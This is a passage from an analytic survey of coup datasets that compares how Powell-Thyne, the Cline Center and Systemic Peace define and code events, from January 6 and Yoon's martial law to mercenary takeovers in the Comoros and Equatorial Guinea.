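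Successful coups were much better covered. Other scholars had already identified all 12 in Syria, and Western media had reported each one. The Powell-Thyne data include only half of them, but since reports were available, the omissions reflect disagreement about definitions and ambiguous cases. Ben Hammou and colleagues concluded that existing data on successful and failed coups are largely adequate, but that data on plots need much more work.

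Regional newspapers can provide evidence about disputed coup attempts. For example, the Powell-Thyne data include an attempt in Syria in August 1968, but the Colpus team reclassified it as a plot, partly because the reports they found came from a single Lebanese newspaper more than a week later. Ben Hammou and colleagues found that another Arabic newspaper, *Hayat*, had described fighting between army units in Aleppo on August 14 and 15. Several Syria specialists whose books the Colpus team had used for other events also treated it as a real attempt.

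The evidence for some of the 40 plots is weaker than for others. A retired officer may exaggerate a conspiracy in a memoir, and an intelligence report may repeat gossip. The study also covers only three countries in one region over 20 years. But Western governments and newspapers were very interested in these countries at the time, so coverage of plots may have been even worse elsewhere.

### Similar totals, different events

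*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares its CAM data with five other datasets. The success rates in the last column are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Dataset | Period | Coups | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Powell-Thyne data | 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 | 49% |
| Systemic Peace data | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |
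| Cline Center data, military coups only | 1946–2005 | 511 | 227 | 44% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| De Bruin | 1950–2017 | 409 | 207 | 51% |

The totals in CAM and the Powell-Thyne data differ by only two coups, but Albrecht and colleagues removed 34 of Powell and Thyne's events and added 37 others. The two lists share about 440 events, and roughly one in seven of the combined events appears on only one list. This is a large difference, given that Albrecht and colleagues took their first candidates from Powell and Thyne and, where the Systemic Peace data disagreed, generally followed Powell and Thyne unless other evidence contradicted them.

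They removed events whose plotters they could not identify, events that looked like mutinies, and events led by civilians, since CAM covers only military coups. They also required successful plotters to hold power for ten days instead of seven, which changes the outcome code for some events without changing the list.

Singh's total is also misleading. It nearly matches Powell and Thyne's but covers 17 fewer years, so Singh must have either counted coups considerably more generously or found more of them.

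Compilers can agree on what happened but disagree on how many events to count. Powell and Thyne list two coups in Congo-Brazzaville in August 1968. On August 3, the army removed President Alphonse Massemba-Débat, then reinstated him the next day. At the end of the month, fighting broke out between his supporters and a rival officer, who announced on September 4 that the president had resigned. The Penn State appendix lists the whole crisis as one event, dated September 4. Matching the two lists by exact date would therefore produce three separate coups.

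### What the choice of dataset does to findings

Some conclusions hold whichever list a researcher uses. In all seven datasets that Ben Hammou and colleagues examined, Syria had far more coup attempts than Jordan or Saudi Arabia. Syria's number of attempts, excluding plots, ranges from 8 to 18 across the datasets, but its success rate varies less, from 58 to 79 percent. The choice of list should therefore matter little to a study that ranks these countries by coup attempts, but it could change the results of one that needs the actual number.

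Conclusions about plots are much less secure. In the older datasets, Syria was fairly quiet in the 1950s and became unstable in the 1960s. But Ben Hammou and colleagues found at least 12 Syrian plots in the 1950s, compared with two in the Systemic Peace data and three in the Cline Center data. Much of the apparent change between the two decades may therefore come from the sources.

The new evidence also weakens the common view that greater stability spared Arab monarchies the coups that brought down neighboring governments. Officers in Jordan and Saudi Arabia plotted repeatedly, and in 1963 alone the Jordanian monarchy uncovered at least four plots. The king of Jordan survived them all, and researchers who want to explain why should look at how the monarchy stopped the plotters.

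Statistical studies have often included plots in their measures of instability. Older studies of Africa, for example, combined successful coups, failed coups and plots in one index, giving each a different weight. Some later studies gave a plot the same weight as a coup. The results of these studies most need checking with better data.

Aksoy and colleagues' main finding was that terrorism makes reshuffling coups more likely. They checked it by repeating the analysis with coup outcomes rebuilt from Archigos, a dataset that records how political leaders gain and lose office, and got similar results.

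This is a more demanding test than switching between two closely related coup lists. Zhu reports that Archigos has about 145 irregular exits by leaders from 1945 to 2015, more than half of them coups. The Powell-Thyne data had 235 successful coups by 2017. A result that holds despite such a large difference probably doesn't depend on a few disputed events, although a dataset of leaders' exits contains little information about failed coups.

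In other research, the way a dataset groups coups matters more than which coups it includes. Using their distinction between elite officers and outsiders, Albrecht and colleagues found that elite officers were much more likely to succeed, but that their coups rarely led to democracy. Successful coups by outsiders were more likely to bring down an authoritarian regime and could lead to a democratic one. They also reanalyzed models from earlier studies of coups and democratization, and the results again supported this distinction. A study that pools both kinds may therefore find that coups help democracy, harm it or make no difference, depending on how many of each kind its list contains.

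The distinction between elite coups and outsiders' coups depends on coding choices. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel when he led coups in Egypt in 1952 and 1954. Albrecht and colleagues class the first as an outsider's coup and the second as an elite coup, because by 1954 Nasser sat on the ruling junta. Other scholars, such as Erica De Bruin, classify coups by the plotters' rank. In De Bruin's data, 49 of the coups that Albrecht and colleagues attribute to outsiders had a general among the plotters, and 40 of their elite coups had none. A researcher who used the presence of a general to identify elite coups would classify 89 events differently from Albrecht and colleagues.

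### Checks before choosing a dataset

A researcher can find most of these problems in a day or two of work before running any analysis:

1. Record the version number or download date, and read the notes on what has changed since. With the Powell-Thyne data, keep a copy of the file, because the announced revisions could change past events as well as add new ones.
2. Find out which older lists the compilers started from. For a second opinion, a list with different origins is worth more than a larger one.
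3. Match two datasets event by event, not by their totals. Allow a margin of several days for dates, and look by hand at countries with more than one event in a year.
4. Read the sources for the events that appear on only one list. In a study of a single country this may take an afternoon, and a specialist's history of the country will often settle a case that the newspapers leave open.
5. Leave plots out of any comparison between countries or decades, unless someone has searched regional sources for all of them with similar care.
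6. Run the main analysis on at least two datasets, and then once more on only the events they share. If the result appears in one dataset and not the other, find the events responsible and report them by name, so that readers can judge whether they were coups.

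## Four recent events coded under all three rules

An old event may be missing from a dataset because the compilers rejected it or because they never heard of it. The second explanation is unlikely for recent events that newspapers covered worldwide, so disagreements between datasets about these events are better evidence of how their definitions differ. Four such events took place in the United States, South Korea, Guinea-Bissau and Niger between January 2021 and August 2026.

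Not every dataset covers all four events. The Systemic Peace list ends in 2021, and the latest version of the Cline Center data ends in early 2026, before the fighting in Niger. Where a dataset has no published entry for an event, a coder can apply its written rule, but the result is only a prediction because compilers don't always follow their own rules, as the American case shows.

### The US Capitol, January 6, 2021

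On January 6, 2021, a joint session of Congress met to count the electoral votes that made Joe Biden president. Donald Trump had claimed for weeks that fraud had cost him the election, and Vice President Mike Pence had refused to reject the results. At a rally, Trump urged his supporters to march to the Capitol, where they overwhelmed the police and broke into the building. Members of Congress took shelter. Police and the National Guard cleared the building, and Congress finished the count early the next morning.

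In its first statement, on January 8, the Cline Center left two of its five criteria undecided: what the attackers wanted and how far they had planned. The attack had to meet both to count as a coup attempt.

The Center added that in that case it would classify the storming of the building as a politically motivated attack, under the rules of another of its databases. It would not classify it as a riot, because riots in that database are spontaneous, and many reports described participants who had come armed and ready for violence. So on January 8 the researchers had evidence of some planning but still lacked evidence of a plan to take power.

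By January 27, Cline Center researchers had read court documents and first-hand accounts and studied videos and photographs. They concluded that at least one group in the crowd had planned, equipped and organized itself for violence, and that at least one group wanted to take over Congress's power to certify the election so that Trump could stay in office after January 20. They did not accept the rally's theme of changing the election result as sufficient evidence of that aim. They classified the attack as an attempted dissident coup.

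The Center thus coded the whole event by the aims of its most determined participants. This is reasonable, since ordinary soldiers in a military coup may not know what their officers are planning. But it means that a large protest can count as a coup attempt because of a small group's plan, even if most of the crowd knew nothing about it.

The credible-threat criterion is more debatable than the Center's statements suggest. The Center required only a "short-term credible threat" to the authority of a branch of government, and the attackers did stop Congress for several hours. It is much less clear how they could have kept Trump in office, because the electors had already voted and Congress could have met again elsewhere. A coder who thinks a credible threat needs some chance of lasting success could reject the event for this reason alone.

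In its third statement, on December 15, 2022, the Cline Center added the label of attempted auto-coup, relying partly on sworn testimony to the House committee that investigated the attack. Scott Althaus, the Center's director, explained the change in an interview with Ciciora, *Why was the Jan. 6 assault on the US Capitol considered an 'auto-coup d'état'?* Althaus said that in January 2021 his team knew only that Trump had encouraged the attackers. The later evidence, though no single item was decisive, showed that Trump had been actively involved in trying to displace the authority of Congress.

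The researchers kept the dissident label for the groups that had planned the assault. More than a third of the 975 events then on the Cline Center's list had at least two labels, and 114 were labeled as both military and dissident coups.

Althaus also said that his team had reviewed far more material on January 6 than on any other event. That makes this entry unusually well supported but harder to compare with the others. If the Center had two years of hearings and court records on every dissident coup, it might find that presidents or ministers took part in some of those too.

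Althaus hoped the new label would help people see how serious the threat had been. In the Center's data, 75 percent of auto-coups succeeded, compared with 56 percent of military coups and 16 percent of dissident coups. But the 40 auto-coups in the data took place under very different kinds of government.

Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, recoded an earlier version of the same data and separated democracies from dictatorships. Self-coups succeeded in 18 of 21 cases under dictatorships but in only two of seven under presidential democracies. Seven cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the 75 percent figure probably overstates the chance of success in a country like the United States. Pion-Berlin and colleagues found that self-coups succeed when the armed forces support them, and Trump lacked that support.

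They too classified January 6 as an attempted self-coup, several months before the Cline Center did. They asked whether Trump had urged his supporters to obstruct Congress and whether the supporters had understood him that way. On the first question, they cited his speech at the rally, his tweet promising that January 6 would "be wild", and his pressure on Pence, state officials and the Justice Department. On the second, they cited rioters who said they had acted on his instructions.

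Some of this evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion. For example, they argue that Trump "could have anticipated" violence, which doesn't establish that he wanted it. The pressure on Pence is better evidence of his aim because it was a direct attempt to change the result of the count, but it doesn't by itself show that he planned the assault on the building.

### Why other scholars exclude January 6

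The Powell-Thyne data do not count the January 6 attack as a coup attempt. Powell (2023), in *Why we don't call January 6 a coup*, argued that a coup attempt that day would have had to target Trump, who was still president. The plan was to keep Trump in office, and Biden was only the president-elect.

Whether the target is a sitting leader or a president-elect matters in practice. Powell and Ben Hammou point out in *Brazil's 8 January insurrection* that a sitting leader will use every available resource to prevent his own overthrow. A president-elect has no authority to protect the transfer of power, and the outgoing leader may work against it. Some of the usual defenses against coups could even make an attempt like Trump's easier, because they strengthen the sitting leader against rivals.

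Other scholars objected to the coup label because of who the perpetrators were. Global Issues' *Was It a Coup?* (2021), published the day after the attack, cited Powell and Thyne's definition and concluded that the attack was election violence. Good Authority's *Was the U.S. Capitol riot really a coup?* stressed that the armed people were civilians, whereas in a coup a branch of the government uses state forces. Smith and Borba report, in the forum by Powell and colleagues, that Naunihal Singh rejected the label because Trump had made his calls to arms as a private citizen.

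Drew Holland Kinney takes the opposite view in the same forum, calling the storming of the Capitol a civilian-led coup attempt. Kinney argues that coups are defined by the aim of gaining executive authority, not by who carries them out. As a precedent, Kinney cites an attempt in Syria on July 18, 1963, which British diplomats described as mostly civilian. The precedent is imperfect because part of the Damascus military police eventually joined the plotters. Some of the Capitol attackers were serving members of the armed forces, but Kinney accepts that they acted unofficially.

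The objection about perpetrators depends on what Trump did. If he helped initiate the attack, a state insider took part, because he was the sitting president. If he did not, the event probably fails Powell and Thyne's test for perpetrators. No criminal court has settled the question, since prosecutors dropped the federal case against Trump after he won the 2024 election. But the objection about the target holds either way, because nobody was trying to unseat the sitting president. The Powell-Thyne and Cline Center data therefore differ here because of the target test.

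The riots in Brasília on January 8, 2023, looked very similar but fail a different test. Lula had taken office a week earlier, so the rioters did want to remove a sitting president, but Powell and Ben Hammou exclude the event because no soldiers, police or civilian officials openly took part. They describe both attacks as coup advocacy, meaning efforts to get the armed forces or other parts of the state to seize power.

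Some writers suspect that Americans judge their own country too gently. After the 2023 coup in Niger, a column in World Politics Review named the United States with Turkey as a country where a coup had failed. The political scientist Paul Poast blamed an "American bias" for scholars' reluctance to use the word "coup", but Powell replied that scholars had not used it for similar events elsewhere either. Laurent Gbagbo of Ivory Coast refused to accept an election defeat in 2010, as did Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia in 2016, but few people called either refusal a coup.

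Powell's reply is a good defense of the Powell-Thyne data, which apply the same rule to all three leaders. It also suggests a check on the Cline Center data, because if they do not code the refusals by Gbagbo and Jammeh as auto-coups, users should ask what made January 6 different. The violence at the Capitol might explain the difference, but the dispute in Ivory Coast led to an armed conflict.

### The Systemic Peace entries for the United States

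Powell and colleagues reported in 2022 that the Marshalls considered Trump's conduct an auto-coup and therefore not a coup event. The published list now classifies it differently. The Center for Systemic Peace states on its home page that its data record an "attempted coup" in the United States on January 6, 2021.

Powell criticized this entry in 2023 because the list had no similar entries for leaders in other countries who tried to stay in power after losing elections. Marshall and Marshall's codebook supports the complaint. In October 2000, General Robert Guéï of Ivory Coast threatened to nullify an election he had lost, then backed down and fled. The Marshalls record this as a resignation. They list no self-coup by Gbagbo and record only his capture in April 2011, as a removal by rebel forces.

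The entry also conflicts with the Marshalls' definition, which requires a dissident or opposition faction to seize executive authority. In January 2021, Trump's side already held that authority. His conduct more closely resembles a self-coup, but their self-coup indicator requires the leader to impose an autocratic regime. Trump failed to stay in office, so the written rules exclude January 6 from that indicator too.

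The home page also mentions a successful coup on January 20, 2025, the day Trump began his second term, but this date falls outside the published list. The Center for Systemic Peace lowered the US Polity score by eight points, to 0, and describes the change as a "presidential coup". It dates the start of the transition to July 2024, when the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution.

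This second entry is even harder to reconcile with the rules. Trump had won the election and took office on the date set by law, so there was no forceful seizure. The Center for Systemic Peace's own data page lists presidential coups among the changes it does not consider coups. A researcher may agree that American democracy declined sharply and still not count this event as a coup.

### South Korea, December 3, 2024

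The facts are much clearer in South Korea, where nobody disputes who started the event. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television late on the evening of December 3, 2024. A military decree then banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly, and soldiers broke into the Assembly building. Enough members got inside to hold a vote, and at about 1 a.m. all 190 present voted to demand an end to martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn.

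As president, Yoon was a state insider, and his televised declaration of martial law, backed by troops, was plainly overt. Whether the means were illegal is harder to judge because the constitution allows a president to declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency. On April 4, 2025, the Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office, finding that no such emergency had existed and that he had sent troops to obstruct the Assembly.

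A coder can give this ruling considerable weight, even though it came four months after the event, because the judges had little reason to fear Yoon. He had lost his powers when the Assembly impeached him in December.

In February 2026, a Seoul court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. As with Bolsonaro's conviction in Brazil, the verdict does not determine whether a dataset should list a coup.

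Yoon's declaration was illegal, overt and backed by soldiers, but it falls outside Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup attempt. Their definition requires an attempt to unseat the chief executive, and Yoon held that office himself.

Under the Cline Center's rules, it is an attempted auto-coup. The president used the army to try to disable the legislature, which has meaningful control over national policy. The decree formally suspended the Assembly's activities for a few hours, and the Center sets no minimum period for success. But the Assembly met and voted that same night, so it never lost its power in practice.

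The Cline Center's release notes do not mention South Korea. The center added 28 events from its annual review in January 2025 but did not name them in the notes, so a user has to look for the entry in the data file.

The Marshalls would probably leave the event out of both their records. They list a self-coup in South Korea in October 1972, when President Park Chung-hee declared martial law, dissolved the National Assembly and replaced the constitution with one that greatly increased his power. Yoon used the same emergency power but did not manage to impose an autocratic regime. A researcher relying on the Marshalls' self-coup indicator would count Park's success but miss Yoon's failure, and would overestimate how often self-coup attempts succeed.

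The rules lead to different results for South Korea, even though Yoon gave the order himself, because they differ on which targets count. This helps to explain scholars' disagreement over January 6, which one might otherwise attribute to the disorganized crowd and Trump's uncertain role.

### Guinea-Bissau, November 26, 2025

Soldiers removed Guinea-Bissau's president in November 2025. Both President Umaro Sissoco Embaló and his main opponent, Fernando Dias, claimed to have won the November 23 presidential election. On November 26, a day before the results were expected, army officers declared on television that they had taken power. General Horta N'Tam became head of a transitional government the next day, and Embaló left the country.

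At face value, this is a coup under all three definitions. Serving officers openly and illegally removed the chief executive. N'Tam was still in power in January 2026, so the coup passes the seven-day test and the Marshalls' one-month test. The Cline Center requires only that the target lose its authority.

The Cline Center nevertheless miscoded the event at first. Version 2.2.1 of its data, released on February 10, 2026, marked event 40411262025 as a conspiracy. In that number, 404 is the standard political science code for Guinea-Bissau and the rest is the date, November 26, 2025. Version 2.2.2 removed the conspiracy label a week later. The release note does not give the event's other codes, but under the codebook's rule the outcome should be "realized".

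Because of this error, anyone who downloaded version 2.2.1 and deleted all conspiracies, as many studies would require, would have removed a takeover that put a general in charge of the country. Even careful users should therefore check recent entries by hand.

The allegation that Embaló staged his own removal is harder to deal with. Dias said Embaló had lost the election and arranged the takeover to prevent the results from being announced. Senegal's prime minister, Ousmane Sonko, called the takeover a sham, and Nigeria's former president Goodluck Jonathan, who had been in the country to observe the election, called it a "ceremonial coup".

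Some circumstantial evidence supports their view. The takeover stopped the announcement of the results, and Embaló himself told journalists by telephone that he had been deposed. The new prime minister, Ilídio Vieira Té, had served as Embaló's finance minister and directed his campaign. This does not prove that Embaló agreed to the plan, since the officers may have kept someone they already knew and may have had their own reasons to stop the count.

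If he did agree, the three rules would no longer give the same result:

- **Powell-Thyne data:** The event should probably come off the list. The officers would not really have been trying to unseat Embaló against his will, and their true target would have been the winner of the election. His consent would not make the takeover legal, so the test for the target would decide the matter.
- **Systemic Peace data:** The Marshalls exclude voluntary transfers of executive authority. They also have a close precedent in Bolivia in May 1951, when the outgoing president handed power to a general after an election that the opposition had won. They record that event as a self-coup.
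- **Cline Center data:** The event would probably stay on the list, because a general still gained power by irregular means. The Center might add the auto-coup type, as it did for January 6, although that type fits poorly when a president gives up his own office.

A coder should not remove the event on the present evidence. Many coups benefit someone in the old government, and accusations of staging are easy to make. The Penn State coders' rule for staged attempts offers little help, because they designed it for failed attempts, after which the ruler is still in office. The best solution is to code a successful coup, note the allegation, and revisit the coding if documents or testimony show that Embaló consented.

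### Niger, August 29, 2026

Under all three definitions, an attempt to remove General Abdourahamane Tiani of Niger would count as a coup attempt, but the evidence about this event is incomplete. Tiani had ruled since he overthrew the elected president in 2023, so he was the chief executive, however he came to power.

Moutila (2026), in *Niger*, reported that shooting began in Niamey at about 1 a.m. on August 29 and identified the mutineers as young officers from regional bases. Niger's defense minister, General Salifou Mody, said soldiers had taken other troops hostage at a barracks and fired on "certain sensitive sites". Ehigiator (2026), in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup*, reported that state television went off the air for just over an hour. The presidential guard pushed back soldiers who tried to enter the palace and later retook the air base with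 Russian help. Several mutineers died.

The perpetrators were soldiers, so they pass Powell and Thyne's test. They might not pass a strict reading of the Marshalls' rule, because young officers from the regions may not belong to the "ruling or political elites". The attack was clearly overt and illegal, and it looks organized enough to meet the Cline Center's rule because the soldiers attacked several important sites on the same night.

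The remaining uncertainty is whether the soldiers' target was Tiani. Their attempt to enter the palace is the best evidence that they wanted to remove him, but taking hostages at a barracks would also fit a mutiny over pay or conditions. The government's description of the event as a "mood movement" deserves little weight by itself, because admitting a coup attempt would show that part of the army wanted the junta gone.

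Most of the details about the palace come from one news agency, AFP. Ehigiator quoted a security source who had spoken to AFP, and the Senegalese press agency's report in allAfrica's *Niger* (2026) also relied on AFP for its account of fighting there. A coder applying the Cline Center's two-source rule should therefore count the two reports as one source. Statements by captured soldiers, or a list of people they planned to appoint, would be much stronger evidence of what the soldiers wanted.

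When Powell and Thyne made their tentative entry, they promised to code the outcome within a week, but the notice had not changed by mid-November. If they keep the event, its final code should be 1, for a failed coup, because Tiani stayed in power and the mutineers never controlled the government. If better evidence shows that the soldiers only wanted to press a grievance, Powell and Thyne should remove the event, and the other two datasets should leave it out as well.

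### The results side by side

The table separates what the compilers have announced from what their written rules imply. The last column gives the test that decides each result.

| Event | Dataset | Announced by the compilers | Result under the written rule | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, January 6, 2021 | Powell-Thyne data | Not a coup | Not a coup | Target: nobody tried to unseat Trump |
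| | Cline Center data | Attempted coup, both dissident and auto-coup | Attempted coup, if a short-term threat is enough | Target: Congress counts |
| | Systemic Peace data | Attempted coup | Not a coup, and not a completed self-coup | Perpetrator: Trump's side already held executive power |
| South Korea, December 3, 2024 | Powell-Thyne data | Not mentioned on the data page | Not a coup | Target: Yoon was the chief executive |
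| | Cline Center data | Not named in the release notes | Attempted auto-coup | Target: the legislature counts |
| | Systemic Peace data | List ends in 2021 | Not a coup, and not a completed self-coup | Outcome: no autocratic regime followed |
| Guinea-Bissau, November 26, 2025 | Powell-Thyne data | Not mentioned on the data page | Successful coup, unless Embaló consented | Target |
| | Cline Center data | Listed; mistaken conspiracy label removed | Realized coup, probably even if Embaló consented | Outcome: Embaló lost his authority |
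| | Systemic Peace data | List ends in 2021 | Successful coup, or a self-coup if Embaló consented | Means: forceful or voluntary |
| Niger, August 29, 2026 | Powell-Thyne data | Tentative coup attempt | Failed coup, if the soldiers wanted to remove Tiani | Target |
| | Cline Center data | Latest version predates the event | Attempted military coup, on the same condition | Target |
| | Systemic Peace data | List ends in 2021 | Attempted coup, on the same condition and if young officers count as elites | Target and perpetrator |

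## Mercenaries, businesspeople and private armies in the coup data

People who hold no government post have sometimes tried to take over a state with money or hired fighters. Powell and Thyne's insider rule should keep most of these events out of their data, while the Cline Center can record them as dissident coups. The published codes only partly match these expectations.

### Honduras, 1911

One of the best-known cases is too early for any of the three datasets. Samuel Zemurray, who grew bananas in Honduras and sold them in the United States, opposed a planned treaty that would have let American bankers supervise the country's customs. He paid for an expedition led by Manuel Bonilla, an exiled former president. Bonilla sailed from the US Gulf coast in December 1910 with the mercenaries Lee Christmas and Guy Molony, and they captured ports in northern Honduras the next month. The US government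 then mediated a settlement under which President Miguel Dávila resigned. Bonilla won an election later in 1911, and his government gave Zemurray generous concessions.

None of these men held a position in the Honduran state, so the event fails Powell and Thyne's test for perpetrators. Their codebook has two labels for rejected events that could apply: "rebellion", which mostly covers challenges from outside the state apparatus, and "invasion", which covers attempts by an external force. Zemurray wanted a friendly president rather than the office itself, but this would not disqualify the event, because Powell and Thyne now accept that a coup's perpetrators may rule through agents.

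The Marshalls would probably record the expedition as a removal by rebel forces. As a former president, Bonilla plausibly belonged to the political elite, but he won by fighting the government's troops for territory. Under the Cline Center's rules, the expedition would probably count as a realized coup because it was organized and illegal and ended Dávila's rule. The dissident type fits Bonilla and Zemurray, and a coder might add the rebel and forced resignation types.

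### Bob Denard in the Comoros

The French mercenary Bob Denard was involved in four changes of government in the Comoros, an island group in the Indian Ocean. Marshall's *Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1946-2004*, an older list from the same project as the Systemic Peace data, includes three of them. SamuelRiv's copy of an early version of the Cline Center data has entries for all four, but they can be matched to the Comoros only by date.

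On August 3, 1975, Ali Soilih overthrew President Ahmed Abdallah, and Denard helped him capture Abdallah the following month. Marshall lists a successful coup led by Soilih. SamuelRiv's copy lists a realized coup on August 3, categorized as both dissident and foreign-backed.

Abdallah later hired Denard to remove Soilih. Denard landed in May 1978 with what the Center for Systemic Peace describes as "a group of 50". Marshall's list again has a successful coup but names the leader as Said Atthoumani, who briefly headed the new government. This may follow from a rule in the Marshall and Marshall codebook, which is to enter the new executive when the leader of a successful coup is not clearly identified. A search of the leader column for mercenaries would therefore miss one of the clearest cases.

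The Marshalls evidently do not treat hired fighters as a foreign invasion. Their definition excludes removals by "invading foreign forces", and all eight cases they list under that heading involve the forces of foreign governments. The list omits the Comoros, although the phrase could easily describe the 50 mercenaries who arrived there by sea.

After the 1978 coup, Denard ran Abdallah's presidential guard for much of the next decade, and South Africa helped fund it. On the night of November 26, 1989, Abdallah was shot dead in his palace with Denard present. The guard then controlled the country until French troops arrived in December and Denard left. A French court acquitted Denard of the killing in 1999.

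By 1989 Denard was both a foreign mercenary and a commander in President Abdallah's security force. Powell and Thyne generally exclude efforts by mercenaries, but their definition requires perpetrators to hold a position in the state, not to be citizens, so the guard could qualify. Marshall's list has no entry for the takeover, perhaps because the compilers regarded it as an assassination. In SamuelRiv's copy, an entry for November 26, 1989, records a realized coup that left the deposed leader unharmed. If the entry refers to Abdallah, that must be a mistake, because he was killed.

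Denard returned in September 1995 with about 30 men and captured President Said Mohamed Djohar. He put a Comorian captain at the head of a military committee, which soon handed power to two civilian politicians. French troops landed on October 4, and Denard surrendered the next day.

Marshall codes the event as an attempted coup and names the leader as "Bob Denard (mercenary)". This entry is hard to reconcile with the Marshalls' later definition, which requires a faction of the country's own elites. The outcome code is also debatable, because Denard's takeover lasted about a week, which is how long the older list requires leaders to hold power for a coup to count as successful. The takeover clearly failed under the Marshalls' newer rule, which requires a month.

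SamuelRiv's copy lists a realized coup on September 29, 1995, and a second on October 5, coded as both foreign-backed and a counter-coup. The Cline Center seems to have counted the French intervention as a separate coup. The entries for 1978, 1989 and 1995 have no perpetrator type, not even "other", so a user who selected dissident coups in that version would not find them. The Center has since added missing perpetrator types to 46 events, which may include these.

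Under Powell and Thyne's definition, the 1995 case would depend on whether Comorian soldiers helped start the takeover or joined only after Denard had captured the president. The 1978 landing is easier to reject as a coup, because Denard's men came from abroad and an exile was paying them.

### Equatorial Guinea, 2004

On March 7, 2004, police in Zimbabwe arrested Simon Mann, a former British army officer, and about 70 other men whose plane had stopped in Harare to collect weapons. Mann planned to overthrow President Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea and replace him with Severo Moto, an opposition politician exiled in Spain. Authorities in Equatorial Guinea arrested Nick du Toit, a South African arms dealer, and the rest of an advance party. Private investors financed the plan. Mark Thatcher, the son of the former British prime minister, later accepted a fine in South Africa for helping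 pay for a helicopter.

Marshall codes this as an attempted coup led by Moto, Mann and du Toit, with no deaths. SamuelRiv's copy of the Cline Center data codes it as a conspiracy of the dissident type. The two lists agree on the date and basic facts, so the compilers probably differed on what counts as an attempt.

The Cline Center's code seems better, because its definition says a plot becomes an attempt once the perpetrators take action "against a target", and Mann's group had not yet reached the country. But the men were already on their way and du Toit's party was in place, so a coder who counts a convoy heading for the palace as an attempt might reasonably count their flight as one too.

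Other entries in SamuelRiv's copy fit the distinction between traveling and attacking. On November 25, 1981, mercenaries under Mike Hoare fought at the airport in the Seychelles. On November 3, 1988, the businessman Abdullah Luthufi and fighters from a Sri Lankan Tamil group attacked the capital of the Maldives. The Cline Center includes the 1988 event as an attempted coup but codes it only as the dissident type, with no recorded role for soldiers or officials.

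Powell and Thyne's rule would exclude the plot in Equatorial Guinea even if Mann had landed and attacked the palace, unless someone inside the government had helped start it. So whether his flight was an overt attempt matters much less for their data than for the other two lists.

### The African Union's separate category

The African Union treats coups and mercenary takeovers as different offenses with the same general consequences. Article 23 of its Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance, adopted in 2007, lists five illegal ways of gaining or keeping power:

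1. a putsch or coup against a democratically elected government
2. an intervention by mercenaries to replace such a government
3. the replacement of such a government by armed dissidents or rebels
4. an incumbent government's refusal to give way to the winner of a free and fair election
5. a change to the constitution that infringes the principles of democratic change of government.

The first four come from a declaration African leaders adopted in Lomé in 2000, which used the narrower term "military coup". The separate entry for mercenaries suggests that the drafters did not want to rely on the word "coup" to cover them. The drafters may still have thought the two categories overlapped, since lawyers often list overlapping offenses to avoid leaving a gap.

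The African Union can suspend a country after any of these events, whether or not a mercenary takeover counts as a coup, but it has to decide whether the government was democratically elected. Djohar had won a contested election in 1990, so Denard's 1995 takeover would have been a plausible case if the rule had existed then. Obiang's claim to protection would have been much weaker, because he took power in a coup in 1979 and observers widely dismissed the elections he won afterward.

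Researchers could record mercenary interventions in a separate category, as the Marshalls already do for removals by rebels and foreign forces. The data would then include both Denard's landing and a revolt by Comorian officers without treating them as the same kind of event.

### Fiji, 2000

On May 19, 2000, the businessman George Speight and a small group of gunmen stormed Fiji's parliament and held Prime Minister Mahendra Chaudhry and his government hostage for 56 days. Robie's *Coup coup land* describes Speight as a "failed businessman" and his main accomplices as seven renegade members of an elite special forces unit.

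Powell and Thyne include the May 2000 coup in Fiji, one of the few older coups that they found in the news media rather than in earlier datasets. Although the event is well known, only two of the 14 datasets they consulted covered Fiji and extended to May 2000. These were the Marshalls' dataset and the one by Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer, and both evidently left it out.

Speight had chaired a state-owned timber company until Chaudhry's government removed him, so he was at most a former insider. The event meets Powell and Thyne's definition because serving soldiers took part from the start. If Speight had brought seven discharged soldiers instead, the same attack on parliament would probably not have met it. The coding would then have changed because of a small difference in the facts, although serving soldiers could at least draw on the army's weapons and contacts.

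SamuelRiv's copy lists a realized coup on May 19, 2000, with the military and dissident types. Both types fit. The coup counts as realized because Chaudhry lost his ability to govern and did not return to office when the gunmen released him, and the Cline Center does not require plotters to take over the state themselves.

The outcome is harder to code under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule. Speight controlled the parliament building for eight weeks, and some politicians accepted posts in the government he announced, but neither the army nor the police publicly supported him. On May 29 the military commander, Frank Bainimarama, took executive power and imposed martial law. A strict coder would probably call Speight's coup a failure and ask whether Bainimarama's takeover was a second, successful one. SamuelRiv's copy has no separate entry for Bainimarama's takeover.

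### Wagner's march on Moscow, 2023

Yevgeny Prigozhin, a Russian businessman, controlled the Wagner Group, a private military company that fought for Russia in Ukraine. On June 23, 2023, he accused the defense ministry of attacking his men's camps and announced a "march for justice". Wagner fighters occupied the army's regional headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and an armed column drove to within a few hundred kilometers of Moscow, shooting down several military aircraft. Prigozhin called off the march on June 24 after Belarus's president brokered a deal.

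The Systemic Peace data end too early to include Wagner's march. The Cline Center's release notes do not list it among the 19 events added in February 2024. To apply the written rules, a coder has to decide whether Wagner belonged to the state apparatus and whether it was trying to remove President Vladimir Putin.

Wagner was arguably part of the state in practice. Three days after the march ended, Putin said that the government had fully funded it and paid its fighters about 86 billion rubles, or roughly $1 billion, over the previous year. Wagner had also recruited in state prisons and used the army's heavy weapons. But Russian law did not recognize private military companies, and Prigozhin held no public office. Earlier that month, he had refused a demand that his fighters sign contracts with the defense ministry. The demand suggests that the ministry did not already command them.

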